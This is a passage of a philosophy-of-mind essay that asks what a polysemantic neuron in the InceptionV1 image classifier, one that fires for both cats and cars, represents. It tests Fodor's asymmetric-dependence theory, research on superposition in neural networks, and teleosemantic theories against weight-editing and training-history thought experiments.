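We could try to break the tie by measuring how far each edited network is from the original. Boghossian argues that Fodor's theory amounts to the claim that a symbol with one meaning refers to its only cause in the closest world where it has only one. Suppose, leaving the raccoon aside, that the cat weight is 0.9 and the car weight is 1.1. If we measure distance by the total change in the weights, deleting the cat weight is the smaller change, and it leaves cars as the only cause. The neuron would then mean "car", and every response to a cat would be an error. If the two weights were swapped, it would mean "cat". A content that changes with such a small difference in the weights explains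 very little, and Fodor's theory doesn't require this measure of distance.

Even if the neuron fails Fodor's conditions, it may have content for some other reason, because he offers them as sufficient for meaning, not necessary.

### A law about cats or cars

"Cat or car" might still meet the conditions. In *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, Robert Cummins describes how the theory is supposed to handle disjunctive concepts. If As and Bs both cause a symbol, and neither relies on the other to do so, the symbol means "A or B". That describes the neuron well, but whether the conditions give this result depends on what it takes to break a law about cats or cars.

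On a lenient view, the law that cats or cars excite the neuron holds as long as at least one of the two kinds does. Breaking the law then requires cutting both weights, which stops both cats and cars from exciting the neuron. If only the cat weight is cut, the law still holds, because cars still excite the neuron. So the effect of cats depends on the law, but the law does not depend on the effect of cats. The same is true of cars, so "cat or car" passes the test for asymmetric dependence.

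On a strict view, the law about cats or cars holds only if both cats and cars excite the neuron. Cutting the car weight then breaks the law, but cats still excite the neuron. Their effect therefore does not depend on the law, so "cat or car" fails the test. The encyclopedia's argument against "dog or fox" relies on something like the strict view, because it requires that the law about dogs or foxes can break while dogs still trigger the symbol.

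The wording of the dependence condition affects which causes have to pass the test. Mariano's version covers every property other than X. If X is being a cat or a car, then being a cat is a different property and has to pass. The encyclopedia's version covers only things that are not Xs. Cats and cars are both Xs, so only other causes, such as raccoons, have to pass.

The lenient view is better for the disjunctive reading, but it includes too many causes in the content. Suppose that an engineer can also make the neuron fire by overwriting its output. Overwriting works even with both weights at zero, so "cat or car" no longer passes, but "cat, car or overwriting" does. In general, every cause that works independently becomes part of the content, even if it is an accident, and only causes that work through another cause, as the fox does for "dog", can produce errors.

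It is also unclear whether "cats or cars excite the neuron" is a law. If it is a law that cats excite the neuron, then seeing it fire at a hundred cats is a reason to expect it to fire at the next cat, but not to expect it to fire at a car. The disjunctive statement looks like two laws joined by "or". Boghossian reports that the disjunctions Fodor rules out as meanings are open-ended, with no complete list of members. "Cat or car" has only two members, so that restriction does not exclude it.

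### The raccoon and the choice of edit

The raccoon excites the neuron through the cat weight, much as the fox triggers the "dog" symbol by looking like a dog. It should therefore be an easy case for Fodor, with the raccoon's effect depending on the cat's and not the reverse. The table shows this asymmetry only for some pairs of edits. In one such pair, cutting the cat weight stops both cats and raccoons from exciting the neuron, while changing the cat-face detector stops raccoons without affecting cats.

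But other edits would give different results. If we cut the cat weight to stop raccoons from exciting the neuron, cats stop exciting it too, so the dependence runs both ways. If we make the detector ignore cats, raccoons still excite the neuron, so they do not depend on cats. We could combine these two results and conclude that cats depend on raccoons and that the neuron means "raccoon".

Cummins makes this objection with mice and shrews. Both cause a "mouse" symbol by way of a mousy look, so each animal is linked to the look, and the look is linked to the symbol. To get Fodor's result, we have to stop mice from causing the symbol by breaking the link between the look and the symbol, but stop shrews by breaking the link between shrews and the look. No single rule for breaking links does both. Cummins admits he has no decisive reply to someone who writes the two different rules into the definition.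 But he objects that the definition would then no longer explain anything, since it is hard to believe that a symbol means "mouse" *because* of such a specially arranged pair of conditionals.

If we defend the test by using whichever edit changes least, the result depends on how we measure change. If we count altered weights, setting the cat weight to zero is a smallest possible edit because it changes only one weight. It stops the response to both cats and raccoons, so the dependence runs both ways. If we count altered responses, the smallest edit that stops the response to either animal leaves the response to the other intact, so neither depends on the other.

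A rule that changes only b does give Fodor's asymmetry without switching edits. Lowering b to −4 stops raccoons but not cats, and no value of b stops cats but not raccoons. This works only because cats excite the neuron more strongly. If cars produced an output of 6, lowering b to −5.5 would leave cars as the only cause, and cats would count as errors along with raccoons. If tabbies facing the camera produced 5.2 and all other cats and cars produced 5 or less, the same procedure would single out those tabbies. The rule turns asymmetric dependence into a ranking by strength of response, so it tends towards narrow contents, as the theories based on probability did.

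The intuition that the response to the raccoon is an error may be right, but the weights do not establish it. Someone has to choose which edits count as breaking the connection with cats, and Fodor's conditions give no rule for choosing them.

### Jadeite and nephrite

The opposite problem arises when neither of two causal connections can be broken without breaking the other. At one time nobody could tell jadeite from nephrite, the two minerals called jade. Suppose that both caused the same mental symbol in people of that time. Then if either mineral had stopped causing the symbol, the other would have stopped too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the symbol therefore can't mean "jadeite" or "nephrite", since each connection depends on the other. It can't mean "jade" either, because the connection with jade and the connections with the two minerals also depend on each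 other.

Cats and cars fail Fodor's test for the opposite reason, because neither one's connection to the neuron depends on the other's. This difference affects the disjunctive reading. The two minerals called jade look alike, so they cause the symbol by the same route, and "jade" is a natural name for whatever takes that route. Cats and cars activate the neuron by two different routes, and "cat or car" describes what they have in common only by listing the two causes.

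The jade pattern can also occur in an image classifier. If a photograph of a stuffed cat matched a photograph of a living one pixel for pixel, no change to the weights could make the neuron respond to one and not the other. Fodor discussed a similar case, from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, in which a person has met only lifelike robot cats and then meets a real one. Fodor concluded that the person's "cat" symbol is true of both, because the person would have applied it to either all along. He added that the person isn't thinking "cat or robot", because that thought would require separate concepts of a cat and a robot.

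This distinction is useful for 4e:55. Even if the neuron's firing is correct whenever there is a cat or a car, the neuron does not need to contain anything that corresponds to the word "or", or separate contents that the "or" connects. On the disjunctive reading, the "or" may occur only in our description of when the firing is correct.

### Two symbols in one neuron

An ambiguous word such as "bank" has the same pattern of dependence as the neuron. People would still say "bank" in response to riverbanks if they no longer said it in response to financial institutions, and vice versa. Neither meaning passes Fodor's test, although the word plainly has both.

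Fodor could reply that the theory applies to mental symbols, not words, and that people have two mental symbols that share a sound. Each symbol then has its own basic cause. For the neuron, this would mean treating firings through the cat weight and firings through the car weight as two different symbols. Cutting the car weight would remove one and leave the other, and "cat" and "car" could each pass the test for its own symbol, if we can also handle the raccoon case. This is the two-content reading, and Fodor's theory supports it at least as well as it supports the disjunctive reading.

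Mariano argues that Fodor has no satisfactory way to count symbols without first looking at their meanings. Physical shape alone is not enough, since the letters "cow" also occur in "cowage", where they do not mean cow. Sorting symbols by meaning would be circular, because the theory is supposed to explain meaning. Mariano also rejects, in passing, rescuing the theory by calling a troublesome symbol ambiguous.

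A neuron's weights offer a way to count connections without mentioning meaning, since different inputs can produce two firings. But this difference is in what causes the neuron to fire, and its output can be the same for a cat and a car. Using neighbouring neurons to tell the two apart would again assign the content to something larger than one neuron.

The alternative is to relax the dependence condition, so that a symbol may have several basic causes as long as all its other causes depend on one of them. The neuron would then meet the condition, with cats and cars as its basic causes. But we still could not tell whether the neuron has one disjunctive content or two separate ones, because cutting either weight has the same results in both cases.

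### Pixels and electrodes

The distality problem affects Fodor's theory as well as the theories based on probability. The pattern of pixels that a cat produces would excite the neuron no matter what had produced it. If cats came to look completely different, they would stop exciting the neuron, but the old pattern would still excite it. If we changed the weights so that the pattern no longer excited the neuron, cats would stop exciting it too. The cat's effect therefore depends asymmetrically on the pattern's effect, and by Fodor's test the neuron represents the pattern.

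The argument is simplest if cats produce a single pattern. In reality they can produce many, and if the neuron were made to ignore one, it would still respond to cats through the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there may then be no basic law for everything else to depend on, in which case the conditions assign no meaning.

Fodor replied that nobody could list the relevant patterns. He argued that, given suitable background beliefs, almost any sight, sound or smell can make a person think of a cow. The list therefore has no end, and a simple symbol cannot mean an open-ended disjunction. Boghossian has doubts about this reply but accepts it for the sake of argument, and reads the theory as covering only distal causes, those out in the world. In *Fodor’s Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, Adams and Aizawa (1997) reject Fodor's reasons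 for denying that symbols mean sensory stimulations.

The reply may work for people, but it is much weaker for 4e:55. Once training ends, the weights determine exactly which images excite the neuron, and no background belief can add to that set. A digital image of fixed size has a finite number of possible pixel patterns, so the complete list of images that excite the neuron is finite, though far too long to write down. A defender of "cat or car" would need some other reason to count only causes in the world, such as the classifier's purpose.

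Some causes bypass the senses. Adams and Aizawa raised this problem in earlier work, which Uslu quotes. Electrodes in a person's brain, or perhaps a blow to the head, might produce the activity that constitutes the "cow" symbol without depending on cows. If such causes count, almost no symbol meets the dependence condition. The equivalent for a neuron is to overwrite its output, which researchers can do to any unit in a network.

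Fodor's test seems better if it counts only causes that act through the input. This excludes electrodes and overwriting without mentioning meaning, and it doesn't change the main result, because cats and cars both act through the input. A defender could instead set aside electrodes that nobody has ever used, since Fodor's conditions mention only things that *actually* cause the symbol. But then a neuron could lose its content just because a researcher overwrote its output.

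### Does the dependence presuppose meaning?

Fodor wanted to explain meaning in terms of causes, without assuming that anything already has meaning. According to the encyclopedia, Adams and Aizawa, among others, charge that his theory fails to do this. A mental symbol is some chemical event in the brain, and many things should be able to cause such an event independently, so the theory needs to explain why foxes would cause it only because dogs do. The obvious answer, that the symbol means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs, uses the symbol's meaning to explain the dependence. Cummins similarly suspects that Fodor has the order of explanation backwards. A "mouse" symbol caused by a shrew is an error because the symbol means "mouse", and it would be an error even if the dependence ran both ways.

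The best reply is that resemblance can explain the dependence without appealing to meaning. Foxes and dogs reflect light in similar ways, so both activate any detector that responds to that kind of light. In an artificial network, we can trace the raccoon's effect from the pixels through the cat-face detector to 4e:55, using only multiplication and addition, and explain why cutting the cat weight stops it.

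But the name "cat-face detector" makes the reply look more successful than it is. If we called the same unit a "cat-or-raccoon-face detector", a raccoon that excited it would not seem to be relying on the cats' connection. The arithmetic explains why cats and raccoons stop together, but not why we should stop cats by cutting the weight and raccoons by adjusting the detector. If we choose this because the unit is really for cats, we have assumed a meaning, or at least a function, that the dependence was supposed to provide. This objection is weaker against the independence of cats and cars, because that result comes from cutting one weight at a time and does not require treating the two differently.

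### What editing a network adds

For thoughts, most of this argument rests on philosophers' judgments about imagined cases, because no one can disconnect dogs from a person's "dog" symbol while holding the rest of the brain fixed. In a trained network, a researcher can change one weight, leave the others alone, run the same photographs again and then restore the weight. This satisfies Fodor's requirement that everything else stay equal. It also tests for dependence at a single time, since the network is not trained further between the two runs.

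Olah and colleagues treat such edits as a test of whether researchers understand a circuit (a group of neurons and the weights between them), because anyone who does should be able to predict what changing its weights will do. They also set all the curve detectors' weights by hand, following their account of how the detectors work, and the artificial version closely mimicked the original. This is good evidence that the weights they describe are enough to produce a response to curves. It does not show whether the original neurons' firing also has a second, independent cause, and the researchers mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

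"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" does not report cutting the inputs of 4e:55 or list its incoming weights. The closest case it describes is a car detector in an earlier layer, mixed4c, that responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. If those neurons get their dog signal from elsewhere, cutting the weights from the car detector should leave their response to dogs largely intact, as in the simplified neuron.

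Ablation experiments switch off a whole neuron to show what the rest of the network does without it. To find out whether the neuron's response to cars depends on its response to cats, researchers instead have to leave the neuron in place and cut only some of its inputs.

The result for 4e:55 could be messier than in the simplified case, because cats and cars might share some inputs. Suppose a detector for bright round things outputs 3 for both, a second detector outputs 3 only for cats, and a third outputs 3 only for cars. If all the weights are 1 and b = −4, the neuron's output is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 for cats and also for cars. Cutting the weight from the cat-only detector stops the neuron from responding to cats but not to cars. Cutting the shared weight stops it from responding to either. The responses to cats and cars would then be independent under some cuts and lost together under others.

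This experiment would also test the proposal that the neuron detects one pattern common to cats and cars. If it does, both should excite it through the same inputs, and no cut should remove one response while leaving the other near full strength. If cutting one set of weights removed only the response to cats, and cutting another removed only the response to cars, the proposal would be very hard to defend. The whiskers and shiny car fronts in the optimised images suggest that researchers would find both sets of weights.

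## What training selects for, and theories that read content from function

Cutting the inputs of 4e:55 would show which weights make it respond to cats and which make it respond to cars, but not how one neuron came to respond to both. On some theories of content, that kind of history determines what a state represents. They hold that a state represents what it has the function of responding to, and that it has this function because a past process, such as natural selection or learning, favoured it for responding that way. To apply these theories to 4e:55, we first need to know why training produces polysemantic neurons.

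### Storing many properties in few neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which lets a layer store more properties than it has neurons, with some loss of accuracy. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to find out when the benefit outweighs that loss.

Each network compresses a list of n numbers into a shorter list of m numbers and then tries to recover the original list. The number xᵢ stands for a property of an image, such as a floppy ear, and measures how strongly it is present. With probability S the property is absent and xᵢ is 0. Otherwise xᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. S is the sparsity, so a high S means that the properties are rare. The network computes

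h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Here h is the short list, x′ is the attempted recovery, and W is a table of weights. Each column of W is the direction that stores one property. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is a measure of total error:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The researchers choose Iᵢ, the importance of each property, to make some errors cost more than others.

A network without a max(0, …) step never benefits from storing more than m properties. With that step, whether it benefits depends on how rare the properties are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five properties and two hidden numbers. When the properties were common, training kept only the two most important, in directions at right angles to each other. When they were rare, training kept all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon.

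A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the five properties are equally important, each direction has length 1, b is 0, and each present property has the value 1. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the rest are 144 degrees apart. If one property is present, the network recovers it correctly as 1. The outputs for its two neighbours should be 0 but are cos 72°, or about 0.31. The other two come out as cos 144°, or about −0.81, which the max step turns into 0. The squared error is 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19. A network that stores only two of the five properties makes no error when one of those two is present and an error of 1 when one of the others is, for an average of 0.6. The pentagon is better when properties appear one at a time. But if all five are present, their directions cancel out, every output is 0, and the error is 5, compared with 3 for the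 network that stores two.

Scherlis and colleagues, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), worked out an exact condition for a related model, in which the properties are independent and average zero. Sharing can be the best solution only if

E[x⁴] / E[x²]² > 3

If a property is present with probability p, and is +1 or −1 equally often when present, the ratio is p/p² = 1/p. Sharing a dimension can therefore help if the property is present less than a third of the time. Even then, only properties of intermediate importance share dimensions, while the most important each get their own and the least important get none.

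These results concern directions, not neurons. In the first model, we could rotate all the directions together without changing what the network does, so the individual hidden numbers have no special status. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second model, with ten properties and five neurons, that applies max(0, …) to the hidden layer as well. As the properties became rarer, neurons went from responding to one property to responding to several. Each property typically excited a different combination of neurons. For example, cats might excite neurons 1 and 2, and cars neurons 2 and 3. Neuron 2 would then be polysemantic, but neurons 1 and 3 would show which of the two was present. The researchers warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

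### Sharing by chance

Lecomte and colleagues argue that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each property to have its own, which they call *incidental polysemanticity*. A network starts training with random weights, so one neuron may happen to respond slightly more than any other to both dogs and airplanes. Training then strengthens both responses.

Their model stores n properties in m neurons, with m at least as large as n. Training includes a penalty on the size of the weights, which drives small weights to zero while large ones grow, so each property tends to end up on a single neuron, usually the one where its weight was largest at the start. Two properties collide if their largest starting weights are on the same neuron, which happens with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of properties, so the expected number of collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m).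 About half of these collisions last, which leaves roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. For 256 properties, the estimate is 64 polysemantic neurons if the model has 256 neurons, and 4 if it has 4,096. Simulations over this range fit the estimate.

The workshop paper *What Causes Polysemanticity?* adds that noise in the neurons can have the same effect, and it presents chance and a shortage of neurons as compatible explanations. An important simplification is that the model trains on one property at a time, so a shared neuron never has to respond to two at once. If two properties often occurred together, sharing would cause errors and training might separate them. The simplification matters less for 4e:55, since cats and cars do not often fill the same photograph.

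A more serious difficulty is that collisions last only when the two weights have opposite signs. If the signs are the same, the larger weight eliminates the smaller. A neuron with a lasting collision therefore outputs a positive number for one property and a negative number for the other, and the sign shows which is present. The disjunction problem hardly arises for such a neuron, because its two states have different causes. Elhage and colleagues' first model also often stores properties in opposite directions, particularly properties that never occur together. But 4e:55 gives a positive output for both cats and cars, and the max step prevents it from giving a negative one. The overlapping sets of neurons in Elhage and colleagues' second model are a closer match to 4e:55.

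### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can also respond to unrelated things in a layer that stores fewer properties than it has neurons. This can happen when the properties' directions are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. If the direction for "cat" is (0.7, 0.7) and the direction for "car" is (0.7, −0.7), the first neuron responds equally to both, although the layer has two neurons for two properties and the directions do not interfere with each other. For this reason, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the overlap between directions and not by how single neurons respond.

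Another possibility is that the network needs a combination of two properties. To multiply x by y, for example, it can use the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

A neuron that helps to compute the first term represents a single quantity, the sum of x and y. It fires when either x or y is large, so someone who varied one property at a time would probably call it polysemantic.

A network might also store a property other than as a direction, or it might use a code to memorise its training data. A neuron in such a code would be like one digit of a binary catalogue number. That digit is 1 for thousands of items that have nothing else in common. It would be natural to say that the digit represents nothing by itself, whereas the neuron that computes a sum has one content, and in the rotated layer each content belongs to a direction. So the cause of a neuron's mixed responses bears on what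 it represents.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) mentions another hypothesis. Some training methods switch off neurons at random, and a network can withstand this by storing the same property in several places. The copies may then have to share neurons with other properties.

### Evidence from larger networks

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in a trained network. They describe a study of the Pythia language models by Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in which single neurons in early layers responded to a particular compound word and to unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from other combinations of the same words. We would expect this if overlapping sets of neurons represented different properties. However,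 the study did not try to show that a layer stores more properties than it has neurons, which superposition requires.

Kong and colleagues (2026) increased the number of neurons by splitting each one into several with fewer connections, keeping the total number of connections the same. On logic tasks, this reduced measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially when there had been many properties per neuron. The gain in accuracy suggests that crowding had been harmful. But the chance explanation also predicts fewer collisions, since n²/4m falls as m rises, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the original sharing was due to a shortage of neurons.

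Other studies show that sharing is common but do not explain it. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the 30 per cent of neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, that were most active for different classes of text. For positive and negative film reviews in the IMDB collection, the sets overlapped by more than 60 per cent. However, the two kinds of review have a lot in common, and the shared neurons may respond to that. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns of a similar confusion, in which a neuron that seems to respond to several concepts may be responding to a single word that expresses them all.

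Superposition remains the most plausible explanation for 4e:55, but the evidence is indirect. According to the AISafety.info article, the neuron "just happened" to get two unrelated features.

### Functions

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because pumping is what helped animals with hearts survive. A heart that stops pumping still has this function, which is why we call it defective. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by function, uses the same distinction between what a thing does and what it is for. If a state has the function of responding to cats, any response it makes to something else is an error.

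Ruth Millikan's version concentrates on the parts of a system that use the state, while other versions start from what produces it. On Fred Dretske's 1988 theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Dretske argues that a state gets this function through learning, when it gains control over the animal's behaviour *because* of what it already indicates.

On Karen Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents what it has the function of responding to. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, summarise the theory with the example of toads, which hunt flies. Small, dark, moving objects reliably produce a certain perceptual state in toads, and natural selection favoured toads with this state because they caught more flies. The state therefore has the function of responding to such objects, so it represents something small, dark and moving.

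Nicholas Shea also gives weight to how a system uses its states, but as Landau and Keren explain, he allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution, as long as internal states have a stable role in producing successful behaviour. This makes his theory easier to apply to an artificial network, which has no evolutionary history.

### Does gradient descent select?

InceptionV1 learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this is similar enough to natural selection for teleosemantics to apply. They write about language models, but the argument applies to any network trained this way. Weights that reduce error tend to persist, as do traits that help an organism survive. The main difference they see is that mutations are random but gradient descent's updates are not. They think this is irrelevant,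 since both processes give a clear sense of what the goal is and what counts as pursuing it normally or abnormally.

Natural selection works on existing variants that compete, while gradient descent calculates what a small change to a weight would do and then makes the change. Someone who thinks that functions require competition between variants will deny that training creates them. But a function theory depends more on whether a thing exists because of its effects, and a weight can meet that condition. On Shea's account, learning from success and failure is enough to create a function.

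Training data can affect what a network is for. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) introduces the subject with a story in which a bank tells a customer that its credit-scoring program might have learned to assess political affiliation if its designers had used different data. The bank also insists that the output of a single neuron in the program means nothing. This second claim does not follow from how gradient descent works, because the procedure computes a separate adjustment for every weight.

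For a neuron with output a, the weight wᵢ on an input xᵢ changes at each step by

Δwᵢ = −η Σ (∂L/∂a) xᵢ

The sum covers the images in that step that make the neuron fire, and η is the step size. The term ∂L/∂a is the rate at which the loss would rise if the neuron fired more strongly. If stronger firing would reduce the loss on an image, that image increases the weight on every active input. If an input is zero for an image, that image leaves the input's weight unchanged. If the training records have been kept, we can therefore add up how much each kind of image contributed to each weight over all of training. Biologists can seldom trace a trait's history in such detail.

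### One function or two

We can apply this to the simplified neuron from the previous section, which has one weight on a cat-face detector and another on a car-front detector. Cars do not activate the cat-face detector, so images containing only cars cannot change the cat weight. Likewise, images containing only cats cannot change the car weight. The table gives two invented training histories in which both weights end up at 1.

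| History | Cat weight at the start | Change due to cat images | Car weight at the start | Change due to car images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses reduced errors | 0.1 | +0.9 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| Only the cat response did | 0.1 | +0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |

In the first history, firing at cats reduced errors on cat images and firing at cars reduced errors on car images, so the neuron seems to have two functions, responding to cats and responding to cars. In the second, the response to cars is left over from the random starting weights. It persisted because it had no effect on the loss; later layers may have cancelled it out. The neuron's only function is then to respond to cats, and firing at a car is an error. The theories based on present responses and present dependence could not separate these cases, since the finished neurons are identical.

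A neuron's response to cars can also be a by-product of training on cats if cats and cars share an input. Suppose that training on cat images strengthened the neuron's weight from a detector for bright round things, which headlights also activate. The neuron's response to cars would then have grown without reducing errors on car images. *Feature contamination* (2024) reports that networks learn features uncorrelated with what they are trained to predict, so we should not assume that every response in a trained network has a use.

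If polysemanticity is incidental, the two responses share a neuron by chance, but training strengthened each of them because it was useful. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the car response is a by-product. Under superposition, too, training strengthens each response because it is useful. In Elhage and colleagues' loss, every property has its own error term, and the network stores a property because doing so reduces that term. On either explanation, the first history is more likely than the second.

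The loss in those models has no term for "cat or car". InceptionV1's training labels include several breeds of cat and several types of car, but no category that covers both. A different task might have given the neuron a single function. If engineers trained a network to brake for anything in the road, training would favour the same output for images of cats and cars, and a neuron that fired at both might have the function of detecting obstacles.

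A neuron can also have one function that has little to do with detecting things. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) examines a small network whose polysemantic neurons respond to most properties and slightly raise each corresponding output. According to the paper, these neurons correct the network's confidence. The properties in this model vary in strength from 0 to 1, so even when a property is unlikely to be present, the best guess at its strength is a little above zero. The neurons make about the same correction for every property, and a list of the properties that activate them would not reveal this function.

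If 4e:55 has two functions, that helps the two-content reading, which seemed to imply that half of what the neuron carries is false whenever it fires at a lone cat. The throat has the functions of breathing and swallowing, and it does not fail at one whenever it does the other. Similarly, a firing that comes through the cat weight exercises the function of responding to cats, and it is correct if there is a cat. It does not also fail as a response to a car. If a raccoon causes a firing through the same weight, the neuron has misfired in its cat function. As before, though, the output number does not show which weight the firing came through.

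Not every function theory supports this reading. On Neander's theory, the neuron can have the function of responding to cats as long as cats reliably excite it, even if cars do too. Dretske's theory is stricter, because a state can't gain control over behaviour by indicating cats if it never indicated them. In the earlier example, there was only a 35 per cent chance of a cat when the neuron fired, but a 96 per cent chance of a cat or a car. If 96 per cent is high enough to count as indication, and the neuron responded to both throughout training, Dretske's theory favours the disjunctive reading. The two theories differ here for the same reason that the two probability measures did.

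### What training records could show

The published descriptions of 4e:55 concern the finished network. To find out which history the neuron had, researchers would need copies of the network saved throughout training, or would have to train the network again. They could then measure how much the cat images and the car images each contributed to the neuron's incoming weights.

A total for the whole of training could mislead, because a weight that never changed might still have been useful. If firing at cars helped from the beginning and the starting weight happened to be right, training on car images would not have changed it. A better test is to halve the car weights in the finished network, resume training, and see whether errors on car images push them back up. If they do, the response to cars is helping the network now. If the weights stay halved, the response is probably a by-product,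 or other neurons have taken over its function.

Some training methods include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The change in a weight is then −η(∂L/∂w + λw), where λ sets the strength of the decay. Once the weight has settled, this averages zero, so

−∂L/∂w = λw

A car weight of 1 can therefore last only if the loss keeps pushing it up with an average strength of λ. If only car images produced this push, that would be good evidence that training maintained the neuron's response to cars for its own sake. If cat images produced it through a shared input, the response to cars would be a side effect.

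Removing all the car images and retraining would be a less reliable test, because without cars to classify, the whole network would develop differently, and unit 55 might not respond to cats either. Any of these tests may also have to cover groups of neurons. If twenty neurons detect cars together, one of them might affect the loss too little for the effect to be easily detected. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies the related problem that some apparent connections between properties in a network may exist only because the properties share neurons.

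The same tests could settle whether the neuron's response to foxes, which was a problem for the disjunctive reading at the start, is a function or a mistake. If errors on fox images maintain the response, then responding to foxes is one of the neuron's functions, perhaps as part of a wider function of responding to pointed, furry faces. If those errors weaken the response without eliminating it, then responding to a fox is a mistake. This gives a reason to stop adding disjuncts, which a list of what excites the neuron does not provide.

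### Properties that occur together

Fodor argued that selection cannot fix content because it cannot separate properties that always occur together. Frogs, for example, snap at flies. Where frogs evolved, nearly every small, dark, moving thing was a fly, so snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things amounted to the same behaviour with the same benefits. Selection favoured the snapping, but we could describe its target either way.

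Cats and cars do not raise this problem, because training images often contain one without the other, so errors on cats can strengthen one response while errors on cars weaken the other. Fodor's objection applies to the limits of each content. Suppose the training images included no raccoons. "Cat" and "cat or raccoon" would then be true of the same images, and training would have gone the same way whichever we used to describe it. The weight changes could not show that the neuron's firing at a raccoon today is an error.

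The standard reply is that an explanation of success can distinguish properties that always occurred together in the history. Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* from selection *for*. If a sieve lets only small balls through, and all the small balls happen to be green, it selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because that is why they get through. In the same way, firing at cat images reduced the loss because those images showed cats, and so had cat labels. The images also showed "a cat or a raccoon", but that fact adds nothing to the explanation.

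Fodor could object that this relies on what would have happened with raccoons, and that images missing from the training set cannot have shaped the weights. But explanations often depend on such facts. We know that the sieve sorted balls by size because a large green ball would not have gone through. For a network, researchers can calculate what would have happened. They could take a copy saved during training, show it a raccoon with the label people would have given it, and work out whether this would have strengthened or weakened the cat weight. If the weight would have weakened, there is good reason to call the response to the raccoon an error. If it would have strengthened, because the later layers could have used a cat-like signal to recognise raccoons, then "cat" may be too narrow. However, the result depends on the labels, and if they had no category for raccoons, it might depend on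 an arbitrary choice of label.

The reply is less successful at choosing between the cat and the pattern of pixels. The toad's state was useful because flies are food, which suggests that the state represents food. Neander concentrates on what the toad's visual system can detect, and concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving. For 4e:55, an explanation of why firing reduced the loss involves cats, because people labelled the images according to the cats in them. An explanation of how the neuron detects cats involves only whiskers, fur and pointed ears. A function theorist has to say which explanation determines content, but either one improves on correlation alone.

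### Swampman

If content depends on history, two physically identical systems can represent different things. In Donald Davidson's example, lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person. Swampman would behave just like the original, but evolution and learning had no part in making it. According to classical teleosemantics, none of its states would represent anything.

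The network equivalent of Swampman would be a copy of InceptionV1 whose weights all came from a random number generator by chance. An ordinary copy is different because its weights result from the original's training. Networks whose weights engineers set by hand, like the artificial curve detectors described earlier, are also different, since Shea's account allows functions to come from design. Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but thinks it would acquire some as it learned from its successes and failures. A randomly generated classifier with fixed weights would never acquire any, however well it classified.

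A defender of teleosemantics can accept this, since nobody is likely to come across such a network. The two histories in the table are harder to dismiss, because they need no such coincidence. They produce the same neuron with the same weights, but firing at a car is correct after one and a mistake after the other. Anyone who thinks, like Usher, that present behaviour matters more than history will find this implausible. Researchers also often have only a network's finished weights, which may not be enough to determine what 4e:55 represents if history matters.

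## What later layers do with the signal

The finished weights determine which later neurons receive 4e:55's output and how strongly it affects them, though they may not reveal how 4e:55 acquired its responses. Those connections matter on Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics, which explains a signal's content by what the user of the signal needs.

### What the user needs

A beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses this example to explain Millikan's theory. In this theory, every representation passes from a *producer* (the slapping beaver) to one or more *consumers* (the diving beavers), and natural selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. The representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumers to do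 their job in the way that explains why such consumers exist. Diving helped beavers survive when there was danger and otherwise wasted energy, so the slap means that there is danger there and then. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that consumers only have to react to a signal, not interpret it.

A consumer can also be part of an animal. The mechanism that shoots out a frog's tongue exists because it fed earlier frogs, so on Millikan's theory the visual signal that triggers it means "frog food", not "something small, dark and moving". This also gives an answer to the distality problem, since neither reflected light nor an image on the retina feeds a frog.

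A signal can keep its meaning even if it is false most of the time. The slap would still mean danger if nine in ten were false alarms, provided that diving the tenth time saved enough beavers. So a consumer whose success depends on a cat being present could make 4e:55 mean "cat", even though cats caused only 35 per cent of the neuron's firings in the earlier example.

But if a state's content depends on how the state is used, that content can be very different from what causes the state. Pietroski imagines color-blind creatures called kimu, some of which acquire, by mutation, a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, and this keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps them escape. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no predators around,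 although it seems more natural to say that the kimu are seeing something red.

### A condition on information

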